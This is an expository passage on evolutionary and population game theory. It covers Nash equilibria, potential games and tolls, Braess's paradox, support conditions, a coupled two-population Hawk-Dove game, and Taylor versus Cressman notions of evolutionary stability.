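With w = 0.4, the arrow at the bottom right corner, where population 1 is all Hawks and population 2 all Doves, reaches 0.4 to the right and 0.1 up. The upward part points along the edge of the square, which means population 2's Doves would gain by switching to Hawk, so the corner is not an equilibrium. The upward part shrinks further up the right-hand edge and reaches zero at h2 = 1/6. The arrow there is 0.25 long and points straight out of the square, so (1, 1/6) is an equilibrium. The other two equilibria are its mirror image (1/6, 1) and (2/3, 2/3).

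### Ordinary games and random matching

In a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with a few players, each player's mixed strategy is a best response to the others' mixed strategies. If each position in the game has its own population of mass 1, and every match includes one member of each population, the population game has exactly the same equilibria as the ordinary game, because each population's state corresponds to one player's mixed strategy.

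A single population that plays against itself can have only the symmetric equilibria of the two-player game. The two-player Hawk-Dove game has three equilibria: the first player is a Hawk and the second a Dove, the reverse, or both play Hawk with probability 2/3. Two populations that meet only each other can be in any of the three. In a single population, both sides of every match are drawn from the same mix of strategies, so the only equilibrium is the one with two thirds Hawks.

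This correspondence relies on infinitely many agents. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (Bernergård and Wärneryd, 2011) shows that in finite populations some mixed equilibria have no mass-action counterpart. Suppose, for example, that 100 people choose between two conventions, and that each gets 1 from meeting somebody with the same convention and 0 otherwise. An even mix is an equilibrium of the two-player game. But if the 100 people split 50–50, each can meet 49 others with the same convention and 50 with the other one, so each would gain by switching. No other split that keeps both conventions in use is an equilibrium either, however large the finite population. In Hawk-Dove, the fact that nobody meets themselves helps to hold the mix in place, because a Hawk meets slightly fewer Hawks than a Dove does.

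### Potential games

A population game is a potential game if there is a single function V of the state x such that adding a little mass to strategy i of population p changes V at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff, F^p_i(x). When payoffs are smooth, such a V exists exactly when effects between strategies are symmetric, meaning that one more user of strategy i changes the payoff of strategy j by as much as one more user of j changes the payoff of i, even if i and j belong to different populations. Road traffic is a potential game because two routes affect each other only on the roads they share, and a car adds the same delay there whichever route it follows.

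Any state that maximises V is an equilibrium. Suppose x maximises V but some agents use strategy i although strategy j would give them a higher payoff. If a small mass ε of them moved from i to j, V would rise by about ε(F^p_j(x) − F^p_i(x)) > 0, so x could not be a maximum. The same argument applies to local maxima. Since every continuous function on X has a maximum, this proves, without Kakutani's theorem, that potential games have equilibria.

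The converse fails. The coupled Hawk-Dove game has a potential in a slightly looser sense that is enough for equilibrium, which depends only on differences between payoffs. For w = 0.4 it is

V = h1 + h2 − 0.3(h1² + h2²) − 0.9 h1 h2.

The slopes of V in h1 and h2 are Hawk's advantages in populations 1 and 2. V reaches its maximum of about 0.708 at (1, 1/6) and (1/6, 1). At (2/3, 2/3) it is only about 0.667, and it rises if one population gains Hawks while the other loses them. That state is still an equilibrium because both slopes are zero there. In one of Sandholm's examples, an equilibrium is the state with the lowest potential. The equilibria of a potential game are exactly the states that satisfy the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for maximising V, which a state can satisfy without being a maximum. If V is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, every equilibrium maximises it. Congestion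 games whose delays increase with traffic have concave potentials.

A state that maximises V need not maximise the average payoff. In a congestion game, V is minus the total area under the roads' delay curves, each measured up to that road's current traffic. In the earlier example of an hour-long road and one that takes f hours when a fraction f of drivers use it, V = −(1 − f) − f²/2. This is highest at f = 1, while total travel time is lowest at f = 1/2.

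Sandholm also gives an example of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's commute longer. Two routes lead from home to work, and each combines an expressway that takes 4 + 20u minutes with a bridge that takes 2 + 30u², where u is the fraction of all drivers on it. At equilibrium the drivers split evenly and take 23.5 minutes. A planner then adds a link between the two bridges that takes 1 + 20u minutes. The first driver to use both bridges gets to work in 20 minutes, so others follow. At the new equilibrium, which is unique because V is concave, about 7.7% of drivers use the link and every route takes about 23.9 minutes.

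A planner can correct this kind of result with tolls. If each agent pays for the effect of its choice on others' payoffs, the new game has a potential equal to the total payoff of the original game. In the two-road example, the toll on the second road is worth f hours, because the travel time of the fraction f of drivers there rises at a rate of one as more drivers join. Drivers then compare 2f hours on the second road with 1 hour on the first, and half take each road, as the planner wanted.

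### Agents whose circumstances change

In all these games an agent's payoff function is fixed. But a bird's readiness to fight for food depends on how hungry it is, and the fight affects how hungry it will be. Elokda and colleagues model such cases as dynamic population games, in which each agent has a fixed type and a private state that changes as it plays. An agent's chances of moving between private states may depend on its action and on what everyone else does. The social state consists of a policy, which gives the mix of actions for each type in each private state, and the distribution of agents over the private states.

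An agent values an action by its immediate reward plus its discounted future rewards, assuming that it will return to the policy after this one choice and that the social state will stay the same. A stationary equilibrium is a social state in which every mix in the policy is a best response by this measure and the distribution over private states stays the same as agents move between them. In such a state, an agent can't gain by departing from the policy once, so it can't gain by departing several times either.

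Elokda and colleagues prove that this definition reduces to Nash's condition, although it looks more complicated. They build an ordinary population game with a population of mass 1 for each combination of type and private state. The payoffs in these populations are the values of the actions. For each type they add an artificial population whose strategies are the private states. In that population, the payoff of a private state is the net rate at which agents of that type flow into it.

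Let d be the current distribution of a type over its private states, and let z be the distribution after all its agents have moved once. The artificial population's payoffs are a positive multiple of z − d. If z differs from d, then setting y = z in the variational inequality gives a positive multiple of the squared length of z − d, which violates the inequality. If z = d, all the payoffs are zero and the inequality holds. The equilibria of the artificial population are therefore exactly the distributions that reproduce themselves. By the general existence theorem, every dynamic population game then has a stationary equilibrium.

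Elokda and colleagues point out that a population may never reach a stationary equilibrium. Suppose every hungry bird will be fed the next day and every fed bird will be hungry the next day, whatever it does. The only stationary distribution has half the birds hungry. If all the birds start hungry, they will all be fed the next day, all hungry the day after, and so on indefinitely.

### How agents could arrive at an equilibrium

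The main objection to mutual best response is that it describes a state that would sustain itself if agents were already there, but not how they would get there. Sandholm writes that if agents do not reach an equilibrium, the fact that it is self-sustaining "becomes moot". The assumption that they reach one is especially strong for large populations, where thousands of strangers would have to coordinate on one state, sometimes out of several.

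Some theorists reply that agents can reason their way to equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger consider two players who each have a conjecture, a probability distribution over what the other will do. They show that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture. Neither player needs to know that the other knows these things, and so on without end, though theorists had often supposed this was necessary. The result is of limited help for population games, because knowing the other's conjecture is a demanding assumption even for two players, and the theorem does not explain how they come to know it.

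Other theorists rely on experience, as Nash did in the mass-action argument. The gap in that argument is its assumption that frequencies are stable. In a seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, Weibull examined what follows without it. If agents revise their choices now and then and tend to move towards some strategies with above-average payoffs, including ones that nobody currently uses, then any state at which behaviour stops changing is a Nash equilibrium. This can fail if agents only copy each other, since a population made up entirely of Hawks has no Doves to copy and stays that way even if Doves would earn more. But under a broad class of copying rules, a state to which the population returns after small disturbances must be an equilibrium.

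At the same seminar Reinhard Selten, in a talk prepared with Peter Hammerstein, gave a similar result for biology. In a standard model of inheritance with two genes, a population under natural selection may stay for a while at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, until a new mutation moves it on. They compared this process of selection and mutation to a streetcar that stops several times before its terminus. If the process ends anywhere, it ends at a Nash equilibrium.

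These results identify where behaviour can come to rest, but they do not show that it will. Sandholm shows that in potential games, if strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster, V rises as long as the state is changing. If behaviour also stops only at Nash equilibria, the population approaches equilibrium from every starting point. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium has a third of the population on each strategy, but from any other state the payoffs push the population around the triangle of possible states instead of towards the middle. Sandholm concludes that the Nash prediction has a justification in games where adjustment leads to equilibrium, but may be unwarranted in other games.

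## Which strategies each population uses at equilibrium

The definition of equilibrium compares each population's mix with the infinitely many other mixes it could have used. Checking the pure strategies is enough, because a mix is a best response exactly when every strategy in it has the highest payoff. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, calls this the best response condition. The corresponding support condition for a population game is that, at a Nash equilibrium, all the strategies a population uses have the same payoff and no unused strategy has a higher one. The equilibrium is quasistrict if every unused strategy has a strictly lower payoff.

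### Ties within a population

The two towns with a shared motorway show how the condition locates an equilibrium. Let a and b be the numbers of drivers from towns A and B on the motorway, in thousands. The motorway and the country road have the same delay formulas as before, and the ferry takes 25 minutes plus 10 for every thousand cars. If both towns use both of their options, then

10 + 10(a + b) = 9 + 10(3 − a) for town A, and
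10 + 10(a + b) = 25 + 10(1 − b) for town B.

The solution is a = 1.1 and b = 0.7, and every trip takes 28 minutes.

The two towns have equal travel times here only because both use the motorway. If a level crossing outside town B delayed all its drivers by 5 minutes, whichever way they went, they would take 33 minutes and A's drivers would still take 28. Nobody would gain by changing route, so the state would still be an equilibrium. Equilibrium depends only on the payoff differences between strategies within each population. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, isolates these differences by subtracting from each payoff the average over that population's strategies, which removes the population's overall payoff level.

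Populations with identical options can get different payoffs at equilibrium. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, where 40% of meetings are within an agent's own population, the equilibrium (1, 1/6) gives each member of population 1 a payoff of 0.75 and each member of population 2 a payoff of 1/3. Members of population 2 would be better off in population 1, but they can change only their strategy.

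### Whose mix creates the tie

When a population mixes at equilibrium, the strategies it uses must earn equal payoffs. In random matching between two populations, each population's payoffs depend only on what the other population does, so the other population's mix must make them equal. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) analyses the Battle of the Sexes as one of its examples. Opera fans meet film fans, and each agent goes either to the opera or to the cinema. An opera fan gets 3 from meeting a film fan at the opera and 2 from meeting one at the cinema. A film fan gets 2 and 3 respectively. Agents who go to different places get nothing.

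Let p be the share of opera fans who go to the opera, and q the share of film fans who do. Opera fans are indifferent when 3q = 2(1 − q), so their payoffs determine the film fans' mix, q = 2/5. Film fans are indifferent when 2p = 3(1 − p), so their payoffs determine the opera fans' mix, p = 3/5.

If opera fans valued a shared evening at the opera at 8 instead of 3, the first equation would become 8q = 2(1 − q), and q would fall to 1/5. The opera fans' mix would stay at 3/5, because it depends on the film fans' payoffs. At the new mixed equilibrium, fewer film fans go to the opera, which keeps the opera from being the better choice for opera fans. The film fans have no incentive to make this change, since they are indifferent between the two events.

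Own-population effects let a population's own mix help to create its tie. Suppose that an injury in the Hawk-Dove game costs members of population 2 more than members of population 1, 4 instead of 3. Hawk and Dove then tie in population 1 when its members face a Hawk share of 2/3, and in population 2 when its members face a share of 1/2. If both populations mix, then

w h1 + (1 − w) h2 = 2/3 and w h2 + (1 − w) h1 = 1/2.

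Solving the two equations gives these shares of Hawks:

| w | Population 1 (injury costs 3) | Population 2 (injury costs 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

At w = 1 the populations never meet, and the one that loses more from injury has fewer Hawks. At w = 0 it has more Hawks, because its mix has to make the other population indifferent between Hawk and Dove. No equilibrium has both populations mixing when w is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. At w = 1/2, both populations face the same share of Hawks, but one is indifferent only when that share is 2/3 and the other only when it is 1/2. At other values in this range, indifference in both populations would require one of them to have a share of Hawks above 1.

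### Populations linked by one shared quantity

The same conflict arises whenever several populations respond to a single total. Suppose two groups, each of mass 1, can use a road whose cost equals the total mass X on it. Group 1's outside option costs 1.5, and group 2's costs 1.2. Group 1 can split between its options only if X = 1.5, and group 2 only if X = 1.2, so they cannot both split.

If any members of group 1 stayed off the road at equilibrium, X would have to be at least 1.5. Group 2 would then stay off the road entirely, leaving X at 1 or less, a contradiction. So all of group 1 is on the road. Group 2 must split, because its members would do better outside if all of them joined (X = 2) and better on the road if none did (X = 1). The split requires X = 1.2, which puts 0.2 of group 2's members on the road. Group 1 incurs 1.2, which is 0.3 less than its outside option.

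Now let both outside options cost 1.2. If X were below 1.2, everybody would take the road and X would be 2. If X were above 1.2, nobody would take it and X would be 0. So X must be exactly 1.2, but any split of that total between the groups is an equilibrium, from 1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 1.

Suppose that any number of populations each choose between the road and an alternative, and that the road's advantage for each population falls strictly as X rises. Each population can then mix at no more than one value of X, so two populations can both mix at an equilibrium only if their values are equal. A slight change in one population's costs would make the values differ, so generically at most one population mixes.

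It is also possible that no group splits between the road and its outside option. Suppose four groups of mass 0.5 have outside options that cost 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The first two groups use the road, which then costs 1.0, and the other two stay off it. If the third group's outside option cost 1.1 instead of 0.9, a fifth of that group would use the road, raising its cost to 1.1.

Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, extends the argument to any number of actions. Every population can choose any of α actions, and the payoff of an action falls strictly as the total mass using it grows, at a rate that may differ between populations. (An outside option with a constant cost is a limiting case.) A population with k best responses contributes k − 1 equations, since k payoffs have to tie. The unknowns are the total masses on the α actions, and because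 these add up to the whole mass, only α − 1 of them are free. More equations than unknowns have a solution only by coincidence. So, generically,

Σ_p (number of strategies in b^p(x) − 1) ≤ α − 1 at equilibrium.

"Generically" here means that, with finitely many populations, the games that satisfy the inequality include an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change in payoffs can move any game into this set, and no sufficiently small change moves a game already in it out.

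With two actions, the inequality again lets at most one population mix. With three, two populations can each mix between two actions, but not the same two, as the two towns do. Suppose instead that both towns could use the country road and that both split between it and the motorway. If 100 drivers from A moved from the country road to the motorway and 100 from B moved the other way, neither road's traffic would change, so the new state would also be an equilibrium. Milchtaich proves that a game of this kind generically has only one equilibrium, which rules out such swaps. Any two populations then have at most one best response in common. Even in the exceptional games, the total mass on each action is the same at every equilibrium.

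Milchtaich applies the result to ecology, with species as populations and habitats as actions. A species is a specialist if only one habitat is best for it at equilibrium. Generically, there are fewer non-specialist species than habitats, so if 20 species feed in 5 habitats, at least 16 are specialists.

### The Hawk-Dove equilibria as w changes

The coupled Hawk-Dove game is not a crowding game except at w = 1/2, because its populations generally face different shares of Hawks. With the original injury cost of 3 in both populations, Hawk and Dove tie when an agent faces a Hawk share of 2/3. The two shares, y1 = w h1 + (1 − w) h2 and y2 = w h2 + (1 − w) h1, differ by

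y1 − y2 = (2w − 1)(h1 − h2).

If w is above 1/2, members of the population with more Hawks also face more Hawks. Below 1/2, they face fewer.

When h1 = h2, each population faces a share of Hawks equal to its own, whatever w is. Hawk would be the better choice if that share were 0, and Dove would be better if it were 1, so the only equilibrium with h1 = h2 is (2/3, 2/3), and it exists for every w.

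Now suppose that h1 is greater than h2. Population 1 has some Hawks, so Hawk must be a best response there, which requires y1 ≤ 2/3. Population 2 has some Doves, so Dove must be a best response there, which requires y2 ≥ 2/3. When w > 1/2, y1 is greater than y2, so the two conditions cannot both hold. When w = 1/2, y1 and y2 are equal, so both must be 2/3, and every state with h1 + h2 = 4/3 is an equilibrium. These states form a line from (1, 1/3) to (1/3, 1), and they correspond to the splits of the shared road when both outside options cost 1.2.

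Below w = 1/2, y1 is less than y2, so at most one population can be indifferent. That leaves three possibilities.

1. Population 1 is all Hawk and population 2 all Dove. Then y1 = w and y2 = 1 − w. The condition y2 ≥ 2/3 gives w ≤ 1/3, and y1 ≤ 2/3 then holds as well.
2. Population 1 is all Hawk and population 2 mixes. Then y2 = w h2 + 1 − w must equal 2/3, so h2 = 1 − 1/(3w). This is positive when w is above 1/3. Population 1 faces fewer Hawks than population 2, so Hawk is strictly better there.
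3. Population 1 mixes and population 2 is all Dove. Then y1 = w h1 must equal 2/3, so h1 = 2/(3w). This is greater than 1 for every w below 2/3, so no such equilibrium exists.

Exchanging the populations gives the equilibria with more Hawks in population 2. The full map is:

| w | Equilibria (h1, h2) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (2/3, 2/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3), (1, 1 − 1/(3w)) and (1 − 1/(3w), 1) |
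| 1/2 | every state with h1 + h2 = 4/3 |
| above 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) only |

In a hybrid equilibrium, one population uses a single strategy and the other mixes. As w rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the mixing population's share of Hawks rises from 0 to 1/3, passing 1/6 at w = 0.4. The hybrids therefore connect the pure states to the ends of the line of equilibria at w = 1/2. At w = 1/3, (1, 0) is an equilibrium but not a quasistrict one, because Hawk and Dove give population 2 the same payoff.

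The boundaries depend on the payoffs. With a prize v and an injury cost c, Hawk and Dove earn the same when a share v/c of opponents are Hawks, and the pure states are equilibria for w up to the smaller of v/c and 1 − v/c. If c = 2v, this limit is 1/2 and there are no hybrids. If c is larger than 2v, one population in each hybrid is all Dove instead of all Hawk. For example, with v = 2, c = 6 and w = 0.4, one population is all Dove and 5/6 of the other are Hawks.

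Benndorf and colleagues derive the same boundaries from the replicator dynamic, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over its population's average. They study which equilibria are stable, and their rest points include states that are not equilibria. At w = 0.8, for instance, the state (0, 5/6) is a rest point. Hawk and Dove earn the same payoff in population 2, and population 1 is all Dove. A Hawk in population 1 would earn 0.75 more than a Dove, so the state fails the support condition, but a strategy that nobody uses cannot grow under the replicator dynamic. In a later study of all symmetric games with two strategies, they find ten regions with different sets of stable points, some of them hybrid.

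Trying each combination of pure and mixed populations still works for more than two populations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. When each population has two strategies, it can use only the first, only the second, or a mix of both, which gives 9 combinations for two populations and 27 for three. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) also classifies the equilibria of randomly generated games by whether each population is pure or mixed.

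### Supports of equal size

The Hawk-Dove game has no hybrids at w = 0, when agents meet only the other population. If everybody in population 1 plays Hawk, Dove is strictly better for population 2 whatever its own mix, so population 2 cannot be indifferent. More generally, no nondegenerate two-player game has hybrids. Von Stengel defines a game as nondegenerate if no mix of either player has more pure best responses than the number of strategies it uses, so a pure strategy has only one pure best response and the other population cannot mix. Most games are nondegenerate because a mix of k strategies has k − 1 free probabilities, which is enough to make k of the opponent's strategies tie, and more than k tie only by coincidence.

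In a nondegenerate game between two players, both use the same number of strategies at every equilibrium. Suppose player 1 uses s1 strategies and player 2 uses s2. Player 1 uses only best responses to player 2's mix, and because the game is nondegenerate, there are at most s2 of these, so s1 ≤ s2. The same argument for player 2 gives s2 ≤ s1. The result also holds for random matching between two populations, which has the same equilibria.

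It also gives a way to find every equilibrium: take each pair of equal-sized supports, solve the indifference equations, and check the answers. In an example from von Stengel, one population, called buyers here, has three strategies, and the other, the sellers, has two. Each cell gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's:

| Buyer's strategy | Seller plays Left | Seller plays Right |
|---|---|---|
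| Top | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

If a share q of sellers play Left, the buyers' payoffs are 3 from Top, 5 − 3q from Middle and 6 − 6q from Bottom. Buyers could mix any of three pairs of strategies.

1. Middle and Bottom tie at q = 1/3. Both then pay 4, which is more than Top's 3. Sellers must be indifferent as well. If a share m of buyers play Middle and the rest Bottom, sellers get 3 − m from Left and 4m from Right, so m = 3/5. This is an equilibrium.
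2. Top and Middle tie at q = 2/3. Both pay 3 and Bottom pays 2. Sellers are indifferent if two thirds of buyers play Top, so this is also an equilibrium.
3. Top and Bottom tie at q = 1/2, but both then pay 3 while Middle pays 3.5, so buyers would switch to Middle. The tie is not at the highest payoff, and the support condition fails.

Among the six pairs of pure strategies, only Top with Left is an equilibrium. Buyers never use all three strategies at equilibrium, because that would require q to equal both 1/3 and 2/3.

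The rule can fail when two payoffs are exactly equal. *On testing degeneracy of games* (2015) changes the sellers' payoffs for playing Right to 3, 6 and 1. When all buyers play Top, sellers now get 3 from either strategy, so they can mix even though buyers do not. Top remains the buyers' best response as long as the share q of sellers playing Left is at least 2/3, so every q from 2/3 to 1 gives an equilibrium.

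The equal-support rule requires exactly two populations and no own-population effects. In the Hawk-Dove game with w between 1/3 and 1/2, the mixing population's own Hawks help keep its strategies tied, so hybrids exist without any coincidence. The rule also fails with three populations. If the opera and film fans are joined by a population that always prefers to stay at home and affects nobody else, the three supports can have sizes 2, 2 and 1.

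### Two symmetric games in place of one asymmetric game

In the Battle of the Sexes, each population's payoffs determine the other's mix. The same crossover lets a modeller split a matching game into two smaller problems. Tuyls and colleagues treat each population's payoff table as a game that a single population plays against itself. They number both populations' strategies from 1 to n and consider states in which the two populations use strategies with the same numbers. They prove that such a state (x^1, x^2) is an equilibrium exactly when x^2 is an equilibrium of the single-population game with population 1's payoffs and x^1 is an equilibrium of the one with population 2's payoffs.

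By the support condition, every strategy that population 1 uses at an equilibrium is a best response to x^2. Population 2 uses the strategies with the same numbers, so if a single population had population 1's payoffs and state x^2, every strategy it used would be a best response to x^2. The same reasoning applies to x^1 with population 2's payoffs, and to the converse.

With the opera fans' payoffs, a single population has three equilibria, with everybody at the opera, everybody at the cinema, or 2/5 at the opera. With the film fans' payoffs, the mixed equilibrium instead has 3/5 at the opera. Combining equilibria with matching supports gives all three equilibria of the original game, including the mixed one with p = 3/5 and q = 2/5. The supports must match because combining "everybody at the opera" from one game with "everybody at the cinema" from the other would produce a state in which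 nobody meets.

Some equilibria have supports with different numbers, such as Hawk against Dove at w = 0. Tuyls and colleagues find these by renumbering one population's strategies. Call Hawk strategy 1 in population 1 but strategy 2 in population 2. The single-population game with population 1's payoffs then has these entries:

| | against 1 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | −1/2 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 0 |

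This is a coordination game, in which each strategy is the best response to itself. Its two pure equilibria correspond to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its mixed equilibrium, with 1/3 on strategy 1, corresponds to population 2 being one third Doves. Trying every numbering is enough for nondegenerate games, where the two supports in an equilibrium have equal sizes, but n strategies have n! numberings, or 120 for five strategies. If one population has fewer strategies, Tuyls and colleagues add strategies to it that are always worse than its existing ones. Their theorems cover only agents who meet only the other population, so they do not apply to the Hawk-Dove game when w is above zero.

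## Equilibrium as resistance to invasion

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by switching if everyone else stays put. But a small group that switches together changes the state, and its members may then earn more than the agents who stayed. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, suppose the state is at the equilibrium (2/3, 2/3). If a few agents in population 1 switch to Hawk and equally many in population 2 switch to Dove, the state becomes (0.70, 0.63). Members of population 1 now face slightly fewer Hawks and do better as Hawks, while members of population 2 face slightly more and do better as Doves. Both groups that switched gain, so others have a reason to follow. On a second view of equilibrium, a state must also repel such groups.

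### The evolutionarily stable strategy

John Maynard Smith and George Price gave this idea an exact form in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They imagined a population whose members all use the same mix x, and a small group of mutants who all use another mix y. The mix x is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if two conditions hold for every such y:

1. Against x, the mix x earns at least as much as y does.
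2. If the two tie against x, then x earns more than y does against y.

Mutants are rare, so nearly every opponent uses x, and payoffs against x normally decide which mix does better. Payoffs against mutants matter only when the two mixes do equally well against x. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derive both conditions from a model in which each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff. The mutants' share shrinks from every small starting level exactly when both conditions hold.

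In single-population Hawk-Dove, the mix with two thirds Hawk is an ESS. Every mix earns the same payoff against it, so it must also meet condition 2. Suppose 5% of the population are mutants who always play Dove. The share of Hawks falls to about 0.633, and Hawk then earns 0.05 more than Dove. The incumbents, who play Hawk two thirds of the time, earn 0.033 more than the mutants. If the mutants always play Hawk instead, the incumbents earn 0.008 more.

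An even mix of two conventions is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. Mutants who always use the first convention make it slightly more common and therefore the better choice, so they do better than the incumbents.

The two conditions are together equivalent to a single inequality, which also covers payoffs that do not come from random matching. A state x is an ESS if

(y − x)·F(y) < 0 for every state y that is close to x but different from it.

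The mix x would earn more than y at the payoffs at y. Sandholm shows that an ESS is an isolated Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium lies close to it. If y were a nearby equilibrium, x could not earn more than y at those payoffs, so the inequality would fail.

### Selten's owners and intruders

Reinhard Selten extended the idea to contests between unlike opponents in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980). Suppose an animal is equally likely to own a territory or intrude on one, and every contest is between an owner and an intruder. A strategy specifies a mixed action for each role. In Hawk-Dove with v = 2 and c = 3, "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder" is an ESS because each role's action is the strictly better reply to the other's.

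Selten proved that an ESS of such a game always corresponds to a strict equilibrium, in which each role has a single best response. If intruders had another best response to the owners' behaviour, a mutant could use it as an intruder and copy the incumbents as an owner. The mutant would do as well as an incumbent as an intruder, because all owners behave alike, and as an owner, because it behaves like an incumbent in that role. Its payoff would match an incumbent's against every opponent, but condition 2 requires the incumbent to do strictly better against mutants, so the incumbent strategy would not be an ESS.

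### Taylor's sum and Cressman's alternative

When the roles belong to separate populations, the inequality (y − x)·F(y) < 0 has one term for each population, and theorists have disagreed about how to combine them. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) lists five works with definitions for several populations, notes the lack of consensus, and adopts the one that Peter Taylor proposed in 1979. Ross Cressman proposed the main alternative in 1992. For every state y that is close to x but different from it, they require:

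| Concept | Condition |
|---|---|
| Taylor ESS | Σ_p (y^p − x^p)·F^p(y) < 0 |
| Cressman ESS | (y^p − x^p)·F^p(y) < 0 for at least one population p |

Taylor's definition sums the new behaviour's payoff advantage over the original across all populations and requires the total to be negative, so a loss in one population can outweigh a gain in another. Cressman's requires only one population in which the original behaviour does better than the new one. If the sum is negative, at least one of its terms is negative, so every Taylor ESS is a Cressman ESS.

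Every Cressman ESS is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose some population had a better strategy at x. If a few of its members switched to that strategy while the other populations did not change, the term for that population would be positive and the others would be zero, so Cressman's condition would fail.

Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, argues that the choice between the two conditions depends on how one interprets a mix. Suppose, as Maynard Smith and Price did, that all the incumbents in a population use the same mix. If one kind of mutant enters each population, only the mutants' shares can change. Under Cressman's condition, the mutants always do worse than the incumbents in at least one population, so mutants who enter only one population lose. If mutants in population 1 prosper because of the mutants in population 2, those in population 2 are losing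 ground. Cressman proved that a state satisfies his condition exactly when mutants who start out rare die out, whichever mixes they use.

If each agent uses a pure strategy instead, a population with many strategies can drift in many directions, so Taylor's condition is more useful. Under the replicator dynamic, Taylor's sum is the rate of change of the total relative entropy across the populations, a standard measure of how far the current state is from x. The condition therefore makes this distance shrink at every state near x.

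Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, extended the theory to any number of species. Cressman's condition, which they call an N-species ESS, guarantees stability only when every member of a species uses the same mix. They propose a second condition, RL-stability, which guarantees stability whether or not they do. The two conditions differ only when there are more than two species.

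### The two conditions in Hawk-Dove

To test (2/3, 2/3) in the coupled game, change the two Hawk shares by small amounts d1 and d2, which may be positive or negative. Population 1 then faces a Hawk share of 2/3 + w d1 + (1 − w) d2, so Hawk's advantage there is −1.5(w d1 + (1 − w) d2). The terms for the two populations are

−1.5 d1 (w d1 + (1 − w) d2) and −1.5 d2 (w d2 + (1 − w) d1).

Each term has an own-population part, such as −1.5w d1², which is never positive. Cressman's condition fails only if neither term is negative, so the cross-population part must offset the own-population part in both terms. That requires d1 and d2 to have opposite signs, with (1 − w)|d2| ≥ w|d1| and (1 − w)|d1| ≥ w|d2|. Both inequalities can hold only if 1 − w ≥ w. So (2/3, 2/3) is a Cressman ESS exactly when w is above 1/2.

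Taylor's sum can be written as

−0.75 (d1 + d2)² − 1.5 (w − 1/2)(d1 − d2)².

This is negative for every shift exactly when w is above 1/2, so the two conditions agree here. Below 1/2, it can be positive, but only for shifts in which one population gains Hawks and the other loses them, as in the example with w = 0.4.

Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, also consider a stricter condition, that the original mix must do better in both populations whenever both have changed. At (2/3, 2/3), the condition holds only for w = 1. For any smaller w, if population 2's share of Hawks falls far enough, a small rise in population 1's share is advantageous.

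### Regular Taylor ESS

Many stability theorems need a slightly stronger condition than Taylor's. A state x is a regular Taylor ESS if it is quasistrict, so that every unused strategy pays strictly less than the used ones, and if

z·DF(x) z < 0

for every nonzero z that moves agents among the strategies their own population already uses. DF(x) is the matrix of rates at which each strategy's payoff changes as the mass on each strategy grows. The inequality means that when agents move, the strategies they move to lose ground against the ones they left, at a rate proportional to the size of the move. Sandholm proves that regular Taylor ESSs are stable under several families of adjustment rules.

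He gives two single-population games, each with an ESS that is not regular. In the first, strategy 1 always earns a payoff of 1, and strategy 2 earns the share of agents who use strategy 1. When everybody uses strategy 1, the two strategies tie, so the state is not quasistrict. It is still an ESS, because any agents who switch to strategy 2 lower its payoff below 1. In the second game, strategy 2 always earns 0, and strategy 1 earns (s − 1/2)³, where s is the share using strategy 2. An even split is an ESS, but the penalty for moving away from it grows at an initial rate of zero.

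If payoffs are linear in the state, a Taylor ESS can fail to be regular only when an unused strategy earns the same payoff as the strategies in use. This happens in Hawk-Dove at w = 1/3, where (1, 0) is a Taylor ESS but not a quasistrict equilibrium, and so not a regular Taylor ESS.

### Whether payoffs can be added across populations

Taylor's sum assumes that a unit of payoff means the same thing in every population. That is doubtful when payoffs represent preferences, because multiplying all of a person's payoffs by 4 doesn't change the preferences they represent. Offspring are a more natural unit, but it isn't obvious that one more trout should count the same as one more salmon.

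Multiplying one population's payoffs by a positive number does not change which of its strategies is best, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. It also doesn't change the sign of any term in Taylor's sum, so the Cressman ESSs stay the same, but it can change the sign of the sum itself. Sandholm gives doubled payoffs as an exercise in his 2009 book, and the Hawk-Dove game provides a worked example.

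Let w = 0.53 and move the Hawk shares from (2/3, 2/3) by 0.1 times (2, −1), to about (0.87, 0.57). In thousandths of a payoff unit, the terms are:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Taylor's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | −17.70 | +6.15 | −11.55 |
| Population 2's payoffs times 4 | −17.70 | +24.60 | +6.90 |

In both rows, population 2's new mix does better than its old one, and population 1's does worse. Cressman's condition requires only one term to be negative, so this shift does not violate it in either case. Taylor's condition fails once population 2's gain counts four times as much.

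If the factor is k, Taylor's sum becomes −1.5 times

w d1² + (1 + k)(1 − w) d1 d2 + k w d2².

This expression is positive for every shift exactly when 2√k · w > (1 + k)(1 − w), which gives

w > (1 + k)/(1 + √k)².

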